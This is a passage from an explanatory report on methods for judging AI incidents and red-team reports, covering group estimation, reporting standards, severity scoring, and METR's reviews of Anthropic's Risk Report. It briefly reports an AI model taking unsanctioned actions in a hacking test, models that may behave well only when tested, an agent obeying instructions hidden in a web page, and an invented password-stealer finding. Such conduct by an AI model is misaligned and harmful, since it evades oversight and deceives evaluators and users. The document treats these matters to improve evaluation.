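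The third row gives the clearest evidence that structure alone can help. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Desai and colleagues gave individuals a version of BARD without any social features. The effect size rose from 0.8 to 1.4 when the markers counted only the answers to the problems' explicit questions, so the benefit was not just that people wrote fuller reports. This result is much better than that of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses on the tribe problem, probably because a Bayesian network combines the evidence correctly once the user has entered it.

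The evidence for the group's contribution is weaker. Korb and colleagues note that BARD's effect was about twice as large for teams as for individuals, and suggest that teamwork explains much of the difference. But the teams earned only 41% of the available points, while individuals with BARD had earned 48% on similar problems in an earlier experiment. The effect was larger for teams mainly because the people they were compared with earned only 17%, against 32% for the comparison group in the earlier experiment. Korb and colleagues point out that the earlier participants worked in a laboratory, could earn bonuses for good answers, and may have been more able. Because of these differences, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of teamwork.

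The last row has a different problem. It compares people's first attempts with their later ones, and some people might have improved just by looking again.

A group can also outperform an individual without its members helping one another. Suppose five people write separate reports, their scores follow a normal distribution, and someone submits the best one. On average, that report will score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean for individuals. Merging the correct observations from all five could raise the score further. Part of BARD's advantage over individuals may therefore come from having five people instead of one.

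To settle the question, researchers would need to compare groups using BARD with equally large groups using ordinary software. Korb and colleagues did not run this comparison, partly for lack of resources, but think it highly unlikely that the groups using ordinary software would have done better on these problems. They are probably right about puzzles that require exact calculation. It is much harder to guess which groups would do better on an incident with vague evidence and no given probabilities.

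### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

Averaging analysts' judgements can't produce the right explanation if none of them thought of it, so someone has to produce a good list of hypotheses first. Meeting face to face seems to be a bad way to do this. Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, reviewed a large body of research on structured techniques and found that face-to-face collaboration decreases creativity. An experiment with 21 graduate students in intelligence studies produced the same result.

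*Making better decisions in groups* describes several likely reasons. Only one person can speak at a time, so others lose their train of thought while they wait. People worry about how their ideas will sound, and a group tends to fixate on the first few suggestions. Coulthart still found moderate to strong evidence in favour of brainstorming. The practical solution is for people to brainstorm separately and then merge their lists.

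A fair test of whether meeting as a group helps analysts find more causes compares five people in a meeting with five people working separately, after someone has removed the duplicates from their lists. Comparing the meeting with one person working alone can easily mislead a team, because five people will nearly always list more causes than one.

Coulthart's review also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy, and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. The student experiment did not confirm the finding about conflict, but its sample of 21 people is too small to be strong evidence for or against it. The studies in which a devil's advocate made people more confident in their original view are also evidence against the technique.

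These results may be compatible if criticism works better when the critic believes it. Colleagues can easily discount someone who has been told to disagree. In the four-step procedure, nobody has to be given that role, because the first round shows where people's views differ. A team could save the devil's advocate for cases in which everyone's first figures are similar.

### Training and teaming forecasters

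Forecasting is one of the best ways to test groups, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015) reports on a geopolitical forecasting tournament for amateurs. Teams predicted world events better than individuals did, and amateurs could learn to forecast effectively without classified records.

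This is encouraging for organisations whose incident reviewers have no background in intelligence. But forecasters find out whether each forecast was right and can learn from their mistakes. People who judge the cause of an AI incident may never find out, so similar training might help them less. They could get some of the same practice by predicting things they will later find out, such as whether an official investigation will blame the software.

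Another forecasting study shows how easy it is to give a crowd too much credit. US intelligence analysts traded on the chances of future events in an internal prediction market. In 2018, Stastny and Lehner compared the market's forecasts with ordinary intelligence reports on 99 questions. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market's forecasts were more accurate by about 11 points on average.

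The five readers had also written down their own forecasts before opening the reports. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*, re-examined those forecasts using the Brier score, a measure of squared error on which lower is better. The market scored 0.188, the readers' own forecasts scored 0.194, and the probabilities they had inferred from the reports scored 0.252. Since the five readers, working alone, had nearly matched the market, the reports' poor score may reflect the difficulty of inferring a probability from someone else's prose more than the quality of the reports.

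This criticism is more persuasive because Mandel had cited the market a year earlier as an example of what aggregation can achieve. The criticism does not show that prediction markets fail, and Mandel recommends a direct test comparing individuals, small teams and the market on the same questions. In the meantime, an organisation that wants to combine its analysts' views should ask them for numerical estimates at the start.

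### What two or three reviewers could do

An autonomous bus hit a wall in Toyooka, and the cause was still unknown when the case entered the AI Incident Database. Suppose three reviewers estimate the probability that each of four possible causes was the main one. The first reviewer's estimates are 50%, 30%, 25% and 35%, which add up to 140%, so the correction subtracts 10 percentage points from each. The other two reviewers' estimates already add up to 100%.

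| Main cause | Reviewer 1, corrected | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | 40% | 25% | 70% | 45% |
| Safety officer's error | 20% | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Mechanical fault | 15% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Anything else | 25% | 35% | 15% | 25% |

The reviewers should look at the spread before they use the average. Reviewer 3 gives a software fault 70% and Reviewer 2 gives it 25%, perhaps because one has read something the other has not. They should first discuss their reasons for that row and then revise their estimates. If the gap remains, the report should give the range as well as the average, since "45%" alone would hide a serious disagreement.

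The same method works for severity ratings. Two coders could each divide 100% among "minor", "moderate" and "severe", then publish the average along with their initial figures, instead of arguing until they agree on one label.

Two reviewers lose the protection of anonymity, because each knows who wrote the other set of figures. They can still avoid anchoring on each other's first figures by sending them to a third person at the same time. If one reviewer manages the other, the junior one may still give way in the second round, so the team should keep the first-round figures.

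Averaging reviewers' judgements does not remove an error they all share, such as a mistake in a newspaper article they all rely on. A team of two engineers gains more by adding a reviewer who has read the technical logs, or who works for another organisation, than by adding a third engineer with the same information and assumptions.

These recommendations rest on experiments with intelligence problems, probability puzzles and world events rather than AI incidents. A team could test how well they apply to AI incidents by trying the procedure on closed cases. If it keeps the reviewers' estimates from before and after discussion, it can compare the accuracy of a typical reviewer's first estimate, the average first estimate and the average estimate after discussion. If the two averages are equally accurate, the reviewers can skip the discussion.

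## Writing and judging a red-team report

A red-team report records deliberate attempts to make an AI system fail. It is particularly hard to write for people who weren't involved in the testing, because they can rarely repeat the tests and can check only what the testers wrote down. The developer may have replaced the model since, or may have turned off safety filters for the testers but not for other users.

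### One success in 400

A red-team report might include the finding "The model wrote a working program for stealing passwords." Most readers will assume that the model does this when asked. If the testers succeeded once in 400 attempts, the observed success rate was 0.25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.006% to 1.4%.

A rate that low can still matter. If each attempt has the same independent 0.25% chance, someone who tries 100 times has a 22% chance of at least one success, and someone who tries 1,000 times has a 92% chance. The danger then depends on whether the company would notice and close the account before an attempt succeeds. Even if all 400 attempts had failed, that would not prove the model safe, because the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%.

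The meaning of a 1-in-400 result also depends on whether testers repeated one request or tried 400 different ones. If they repeated one request, the result estimates how often that request produces a bad answer. If they tried different ones, the request that worked might work every time, and an attacker who learned it would not need the other 399. Testers can check by repeating that request 20 times. If it works 17 times, the finding is much more serious than a 1-in-400 success rate.

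Testers often use another language model to judge whether an attempt succeeded, because reading thousands of transcripts takes too long. If that model wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 400 harmless answers will produce about four false successes. A single reported success is therefore weak evidence until somebody has read the answer or, in this case, run the program.

| What to report | What readers may get wrong without it |
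|---|---|
| Exact version of the system | They apply the finding to a product that behaves differently |
| Safeguards on or off | They confuse what the bare model can do with what a customer can get from it |
| Attempts and successes | They take a rare result for a typical one |
| How the testers judged success | They count the judge's mistakes as the model's failures |
| Severity, with reasons | They give a rude answer and a usable weapon the same weight |
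| What the testers did not test | They assume that anything not mentioned was safe |

Anthropic counted unsanctioned actions by Mythos 5 in nine of the 43 runs of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test. Because safeguards were off in that test, the result is a poor guide to how often a customer's agent would behave that way.

A better version of the invented finding would be: "With its filters off, version 4.2 wrote a working password stealer for 1 of 400 different prompts, each tried once. An automated judge flagged six answers. Two engineers ran all six programs, and one worked. The prompt that produced it succeeded in 17 of 20 repeats. We did not test the model with its filters on, or in any language but English."

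### Reporting standards for AI tests

AI developers publish many of their safety tests in "model reports", also called system cards, released with new models. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for what these reports should contain. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria with a three-page template. The criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and scored the test, how they got the model to perform at its best, the results, a baseline for comparison such as human experts' scores, and how the testers interpreted the results.

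Several criteria cover details that a report can easily leave out, such as how closely human graders agreed and whether anyone compared an automated grader with people. Developers should also state what evidence would show their conclusion is wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and any notable disagreements over what the results meant.

Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them.

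The first version of STREAM covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and excludes red teaming. Most of its criteria carry over easily, but a red-teamer adapts each attempt to the last one, so the number of questions matters less than how many people tried, for how long, and when they stopped. A team that stops at its first success will report a higher success rate than one that continues to 400 attempts.

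As McCaslin and colleagues point out, STREAM also sets a standard for how tests are reported, not for the tests themselves. A test that measures the wrong thing could therefore meet nearly every criterion if it were fully documented.

#### How well published reports do

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, even partly. None gave an example question, the full method for getting the best performance from the model, or concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions.

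Individual tests scored much lower than the combined results. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

The missing details can change what a result means. In a virology test that asks models to fix problems in laboratory protocols, OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers ran both models on the harder format, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. A reader of the first result would conclude that the newer model was no better at virology, when the easy format may simply have hidden the improvement. (OpenAI could not have followed the designers' recommendation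 to use the harder format, which they published after its report.)

Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other sources and found that the model beat experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The same model scores can therefore show improvement over the last model or performance at an expert's level, which are very different findings about risk.

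The audit describes three reports fairly, but it is a weak guide to the industry because Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open. The reports also came out before STREAM existed, so nobody had been trying to meet it. All three auditors had helped write the standard, yet they found that applying it took judgement, even with a detailed rubric. For most tests, two analysts worked separately, then all three auditors discussed the differences and settled the few that remained by majority vote. The companies could object before publication. Models have changed a great deal since spring 2025, and repeating the audit on current reports would show whether the standard has had any effect.

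#### Reports from outside the company

People with no connection to a developer also find failures. *FLARE-AI* (2026) covers their reports, which it calls flaw reports. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not the policy is written down. This is broader than "incident", because a flaw need not have harmed anyone.

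Even experienced researchers struggle to find out where to send such a report. Recipients do not normally pass it on, so someone who finds a prompt that defeats five companies' models has to contact all five. A shared template would let the finder write one report instead of five, even if it did not improve the analysis. It would need the same details as a professional red-team report, although an ordinary user often cannot tell which version of a model answered or which filters were active.

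### What happened when medicine tried this

Medical journals have used a reporting checklist for clinical trials since 1996. The checklist, called the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT), includes how researchers assigned patients to treatments and who knew which treatment each patient got. Researchers have tested its effect far more thoroughly than that of any checklist for AI reports.

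Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised a review of 50 evaluations. The review compared trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT with reports in journals that did not, on 27 measures of completeness. Reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Many of the evaluations had weak or unclear methods, and journals that endorse a checklist may also have stricter editors. Reporting remained incomplete even in endorsing journals.

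Randomised trials can separate the effect of a checklist from the effect of strict editors. In *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, researchers gave some authors an online tool that built a checklist tailored to their study, which they had to submit with their revised paper. Other authors got only a tool for drawing a flow diagram. Papers in the first group included 51% of the relevant items on average, compared with 47% in the second. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 points worse to 10 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

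*Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020) tested a more demanding method, which did better. An expert on CONSORT read manuscripts submitted to the journal *BMJ Open*, checked eight core items, and sent the authors specific requests for whatever was missing. The revised papers adequately reported about 1.4 more of the eight items than the control group's. The trial included only 24 manuscripts, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 items.

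The difference between the two trials makes sense, because an author who believes the methods section is clear will tick the box, while a reader who cannot find the information will ask for it. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) also suspected that making authors submit a checklist might have little effect, since published trials still often omit required items (*Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported...?*). An AI company would probably gain more by having a colleague check the draft against a short list of required details than by giving the testers a longer form.

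These studies all measured how completely trials were reported, not whether their findings were true. A checklist applied after a trial has ended cannot change how the researchers ran it. If doctors knew which patients had received the new drug, the results may be biased whether or not the researchers report this, but readers who know about it can give the results less weight. Likewise, a complete red-team report does not improve a poor test, although testers who know in advance that they must publish the number of attempts may start counting them.

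### Scoring severity

Companies use severity scores to decide which findings to fix first. The usual score in computer security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns answers to narrow questions into a number from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 has eight questions, including whether someone can attack over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a victim has to do something for the attack to work, and how badly the attack compromises the confidentiality of data.

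A single answer can move a flaw into another category. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, causing full loss of the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data, scores 9.8, which is "critical". If a victim has to do something first, such as open a file, the flaw scores 8.8, which is "high".

When an attack involves an AI agent, it can be hard to say whether the victim had to do anything for it to work. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page and a user's agent obeys them. One analyst may decide that the user contributed by asking the agent to read the page, while another may decide that the agent acted alone. Both answers are defensible, but they lead to different severity scores. A company that fixes critical flaws within a day and high ones within a month would fix the flaw much sooner under one score than under the other.

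*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) tested how consistently 196 CVSS users rated common types of flaw. Nine months later, 59 of them volunteered to rate flaws again, and 68% of these gave a different severity to a flaw they had rated before. Differences in training or priorities between raters can't explain these changes, because the same person gave both ratings.

The 68% is the share of people who changed at least one rating, not the share of ratings that changed. Someone who rates eight flaws, with a 13% chance of changing each rating, has about a two-in-three chance of changing at least one, so the scores may be more consistent than the 68% suggests. Some people may also have changed their ratings because they learned something in the nine months. Of the users in the study, 85% called the system inconsistent, but 80% still found it useful. It is reasonable to hold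 both views if the alternative is for everyone to invent their own scale.

Red-team findings are likely to be harder to score, because "how harmful is this answer?" combines several questions. Suppose a model gives instructions for making a poison but gets one quantity wrong. A chemist may rate the answer harmless because the recipe would fail, while a policy specialist may rate it severe because the model did not refuse and a competent reader could correct the mistake. They define severity differently, even though they agree about what the answer contains. MIT's two reviewers also agreed only a little better than chance on the severity of harms in incident reports.

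Asking raters separate questions would help with this kind of disagreement. They could record whether the model tried to comply, whether the content was correct, how much it added to what a search engine offers, and how much damage a successful user could do. A report could then give each rating, with the spread between raters, before any overall score. It should also say whether raters scored findings one at a time or compared them in pairs, since those methods ranked the same answers very differently in the HypoArena study. A team can check how consistent its own scores are by mixing a few old findings into a new batch and comparing the new scores with the old ones.

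### Rating the reasoning

A reviewer can also grade the argument of a finished report. US intelligence agencies do this with Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the Director of National Intelligence's rules for analysis. It contains nine standards, which translate fairly easily to red teaming:

| ICD 203 standard | What a reviewer could ask of a red-team report |
|---|---|
| Sources | How good are the logs and graders behind the finding? |
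| Uncertainty | Is there a range around the success rate? |
| Facts and assumptions | Does the report separate "it sent the file" from "it meant to deceive"? |
| Alternatives | Could a configuration error explain the behaviour? |
| Relevance | Who could suffer harm, and what can the developer do? |
| Argument | Do the conclusions follow from the results? |
| Change | Does the finding differ from the last test, and why? |
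| Accuracy | Is there a clear judgement that could turn out wrong? |
| Visuals | Would a table or chart make the results clearer? |

War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* describes a standard on accuracy under which analysts must state their message clearly and must not avoid a difficult conclusion just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That is good advice, but as a standard on accuracy it is a little misleading, because a clear statement can still be wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency adds a useful rule that analysts must write "likely" and not "more likely". A claim that a new model is "more likely" to help an attacker could mean a rise from 1 in 400 to 2 in 400, or from 10% to 90%.

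#### How many raters?

In *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019), 15 trained raters used a rubric based on ICD 203 to rate 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Although the raters had also practised on common examples, their individual ratings were unreliable, but averages over several raters had good to excellent reliability.

Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between reports, as opposed to differences between raters. If one rater's reliability is r, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

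reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Raters | If one rater's reliability is 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

By a common convention, anything below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. A team would need three raters to reach "good" in the right-hand column and seven in the left-hand one. Marcoci and colleagues recommend at least three, and expect real reports to be harder to rate than their invented ones. Few AI companies will assign seven people to grade a document. A company with three raters could have them grade only the important reports and treat small differences in score as noise.

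Averaging ratings cannot remove a preference that all the raters share, such as for confident writing. The study also measured only consistency, so it provides no evidence that highly rated reports reach correct conclusions. Testing this would require rating reports on questions whose answers later became known and comparing the ratings with the outcomes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

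Outside review is the most demanding way to judge a red-team report, and there was a good example in late 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, uses test results to argue that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. It covers more than a red-team report does, but readers have the same difficulty checking it.

The argument in the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The third is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring, that would probably limit the damage.

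This structure makes the argument easier to criticise. Four claims support the third one. Two of them rate such misalignment "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely", but only if they are at least partly independent. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well only when tested could distort two of the four supports, the company's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones.

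Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for the evaluation organisation METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026. But they accepted the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

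The grounds matter because they determine how long the conclusion holds. If a model is safe because it is not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the next model may not be safe. If it were safe because of good safeguards, those might have carried over to the next model. A reader who knew only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this difference.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the methods behind the report would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious objection because it weakens the verdict as evidence. Suppose Anthropic's process would produce a "low risk" verdict 95% of the time if the risk were low, and 60% of the time if it were high. The verdict would then multiply the odds of low risk by only about 1.6. These figures are invented, but they show how a careful report of nearly 200 pages could do little to change a sceptical reader's estimate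 of the risk.

#### What the withheld examples changed

METR had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The verdict did not change, because it depended mainly on the limits of the models. But an outsider who had relied on the monitoring would have been too confident and could not have known it.

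METR disclosed that its review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal report. The reviewers could therefore check whether the argument was coherent, but not whether the underlying test results were correct, so METR's agreement should not count as a second, independent finding of low risk.

Anthropic could veto the review or remove parts of it. METR stated that the company removed nothing, and that feedback led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions. A veto right can still distort what the public sees over time, because a company is most likely to use it against the harshest reviews. It is mildly reassuring that a review this harsh was published.

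#### More access, less disclosure

METR had much more access for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. Its reviewers saw a private version of the report and extensive other data. They agreed again that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

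METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study, showed readers less of the evidence. It reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so that readers would at least know what kind of material was missing.

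Outside reviewers can also improve the report they assess. METR (2026) published two versions of its May assessment of an earlier Anthropic report because it expected the company to revise the text, and it explained how the versions differed. Readers can compare them to see which of the reviewers' judgements changed with the new wording.

None of this lets the public check the hidden evidence from October. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Publishing it would probably not have ended the argument, but other analysts could have offered interpretations that neither team had considered.

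## Keeping a framework from becoming form-filling

A framework that helps people in an experiment can still fail in everyday work. Staff may ignore it, or they may reach a conclusion first and fill in the boxes afterwards. Research on intelligence analysts and surgeons shows how often these problems occur, and a team can test whether its own template is less prone to them.

### Who uses structured techniques

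Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one US intelligence agency for *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, and one in three reported never using structured techniques. Use was more strongly associated with training (Cramér's V of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1) than with whether analysts thought the techniques were valuable (0.23).

Time pressure had no significant relation to use, which is surprising because Artner and colleagues heard complaints about lack of time in nearly all their interviews. Some analysts who call a technique too slow may mean that it isn't worth the time. But a sample of 80 can reliably detect only associations of about 0.3 or more, so time pressure could still matter somewhat. The link with training is also hard to interpret, since courses may persuade people to use the techniques or attract people who already like them.

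Coulthart and two colleagues later ran a small survey at a US fusion centre, an office where police and other agencies share intelligence. Coulthart summed up the result as "most analysts think SATs [structured analytic techniques] are useful...just not for them". A manager who then makes a template compulsory will have it filled in by people who expect no benefit from it.

How people learn the techniques may also matter. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (Borg and Gustafson, 2025) found that American courses treat them as separate tools, while European courses teach them as parts of a broader research method. Borg and Gustafson argue that studies which ignore this difference give a distorted picture of how well the techniques work. They favour using the techniques collaboratively and creatively, drawing on experience of teaching Norwegian specialists, feedback from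 Ukrainian officers and research in British agencies. This is useful evidence of what students and teachers value, but it doesn't show whether graduates of either kind of course reach better conclusions.

### Completed boxes in finished reports

The 63 intelligence papers that Artner and colleagues reviewed include both real and nominal use of structured techniques. The techniques appeared in 6 of 29 long CIA assessments, 4 of 14 National Intelligence Council papers, and 8 of 20 papers in a mixed sample. In two of the four Council papers, they appeared only in a box or an appendix. Some CIA analysts may have used a technique without mentioning it, but the reviewers thought this unlikely in most cases because almost every paper had a note on its research design.

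In one of the better examples, CIA analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgement. They looked for evidence for and against each one, worked out what would follow if it were wrong, and asked whether an assumption that had once been correct still was. Many of the Council's papers, by contrast, listed their key assumptions in an opening section but offered no alternative hypotheses. One Council memo relied on a crucial assumption that the reviewers thought could be challenged.

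Other papers used a technique without showing what it had contributed. One CIA paper set out two teams' competing cases but didn't explain whether its analysts really disagreed or were only performing the exercise. Another paper reported a structured brainstorming session, but the reviewers couldn't tell which of the paper's points came from it. Most of the scenario papers in the mixed sample didn't explain how the scenarios were developed or give concrete signs that would help a reader recognise which one was coming true.

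An AI incident template can also turn into form-filling. An investigator can write "the logs are complete" under "Assumptions" in five seconds. The entry becomes useful when it also records who checked the logs, what they compared them with, and which conclusion would no longer hold if some were missing. A reviewer can test for this by picking one entry and asking the investigator how the report would differ if the opposite were true. If nothing would change, the investigator probably filled in the box only to complete the form.

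The reviewers also praised several papers that used no structured technique, and called some of them outstanding. A manager who counts completed templates would have marked those papers down. A larger review might have shown whether the techniques contributed to the quality of the better papers, but the agencies did not fund one.

### A fixed order or a flexible one

Analysts often depart from a procedure even when they mean to follow it. For example, most of the British analysts trained in the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) departed from its scoring rule. A designer can respond by enforcing the steps more strictly or by letting analysts work in the order that suits them.

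The developers of TRACE, the CREATE programme's platform with flexible report templates, ran an online experiment in which participants reasoned without help, used a typical technique with steps in a set order, or used TRACE. The participants were paid online workers in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree, not intelligence analysts. They answered invented case problems, and coders assessed the quality of their reasoning with a codebook and a key for each case. The people using TRACE reasoned better than either of the other groups.

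The developers had registered their plan in advance, which limits how far they could pick favourable results. But they were testing their own product, and they measured reasoning rather than accuracy. A fault also let some people in a comparison group write comments on the shared source material, which affected 40 cases. The largest uncertainty is what caused the difference, because TRACE and the ordered technique differed in more than the order of their steps. TRACE may have done better because it gave people better prompts.

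The result gives incident teams a modest reason not to force investigators to complete a form's fields in a fixed order. Some sequences are still worth enforcing, such as recording a first probability estimate before reading a colleague's view.

### What happened to the surgical checklist

Surgery offers an instructive example of a short form that seemed to work very well and then became compulsory. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) reports on a 19-item checklist introduced at eight hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The items included a formal pause for the team and confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation. NEJM Journal Watch gives the sample as 3,733 operations before the checklist and 3,955 afterwards.

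After hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist, major complications fell from 11% to 7% and deaths in hospital from 1.5% to 0.8%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one-third* (2009). Hospitals around the world quickly adopted the checklist. In Ontario, provincial policy encouraged every hospital to use it, so researchers could see what happened in ordinary practice.

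Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with three months afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all* reports 109,341 operations in the first period and 106,370 in the second.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
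|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complications | 11% | 7% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |

The Ontario figures are adjusted for differences between patients, and the two studies defined complications differently. Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The complication rate for children's operations there also changed little, from 4.08% of about 14,000 operations before the checklist to 4.12% of a similar number afterwards.

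#### Why the results differed

One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing what the boxes described. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health took this view in an editorial accompanying the Ontario study. Hospitals had reported their own compliance, and a completed checklist doesn't show that the team carried out the steps. The Hospitalist's headline, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, conveys Leape's doubt about such figures.

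However, Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the eight hospitals improved even though their teams did not complete every item. It describes a debate over whether the improvement came from the checklist or from the change in culture around it. If it came from training, attention from senior staff and a habit of speaking up, a province could require the checklist at every hospital without reproducing any of those.

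The first study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no control group, so its estimate would have included the effect of anything else that improved at the eight hospitals during the year. The fall in the death rate, from 1.5% to 0.8%, was based on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. Ontario's hospitals also started with much lower death rates, so they had less room to improve.

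The Ontario study had no control group either, and some Canadian specialists who had helped introduce the checklist objected to its methods. It also did not prove that the checklist was useless, since its confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That range excludes the halving of deaths that the first study seemed to show, but a 10% reduction remains quite possible and would be worth having for such a cheap measure.

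Later research supports a smaller and less reliable benefit. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, and its title is a fair summary of their results. In one American study of 6,935 patients, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but overall deaths barely changed, and infections after heart surgery rose, though not significantly, from 7.4% to 13.9%. The review lists nine outcomes for that study. If a checklist had no effect on nine independent outcomes, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% level.

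The main lesson for AI teams is to measure what people do when they use a form, because completion rates can reach 100% without any change in practice. A team could sit in on a few investigations and note whether anyone considers a second explanation when they reach the field for one. *Surgical checklists*, a paper on human factors in operating theatres, is enthusiastic about the checklist's results but similarly warns that hospitals sometimes implement it poorly.

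### Incident reports required by law

Some AI companies now have to complete incident forms whether or not the forms help them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report.

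Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. To show that they comply, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice that lists what a report should contain. The Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2026, EU lawmakers moved to postpone the main requirements for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later.

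| Field | Where it appears | What it is mainly good for |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the incident | All three | Analysis, as the start of a timeline |
| Reasons the event meets the legal definition | California and New York | Compliance |
| A short, plain description | California and New York | Either, depending on what the company puts in |
| Whether the company was using the model internally | California | Analysis, since internal models may have fewer safeguards |
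| Harm, and who suffered it | EU code | Both |
| Chain of events | EU code | Analysis |
| Evidence of the model's involvement | EU code | Analysis |
| The company's response | EU code | Mostly compliance |
| Root cause, including inputs, outputs and failed safeguards | EU code | Analysis |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | EU code | Analysis |

The American forms are notifications. A regulator can use one to decide whether to call the company, and a company can complete one within 72 hours without knowing the cause. They are poor templates for an investigation because a company could complete every field correctly without considering any explanation. The EU code's list is much closer to what an investigator needs, and companies can supply the root cause after the first report. But none of the three has a field for rival explanations or for how confident the company is in the cause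 it gives.

A field that exists for compliance can still require difficult analysis. Under SB 53, an incident can be reportable if a frontier model contributes materially to more than $1 billion in property losses in certain kinds of attack. If the AI tool that thieves hijacked at Binance ran on a frontier model, the model's developer would have had to judge how much the tool contributed to the theft before deciding whether to report it. A careful company could set out that reasoning under "reasons", but one worried about liability would more likely write the minimum.

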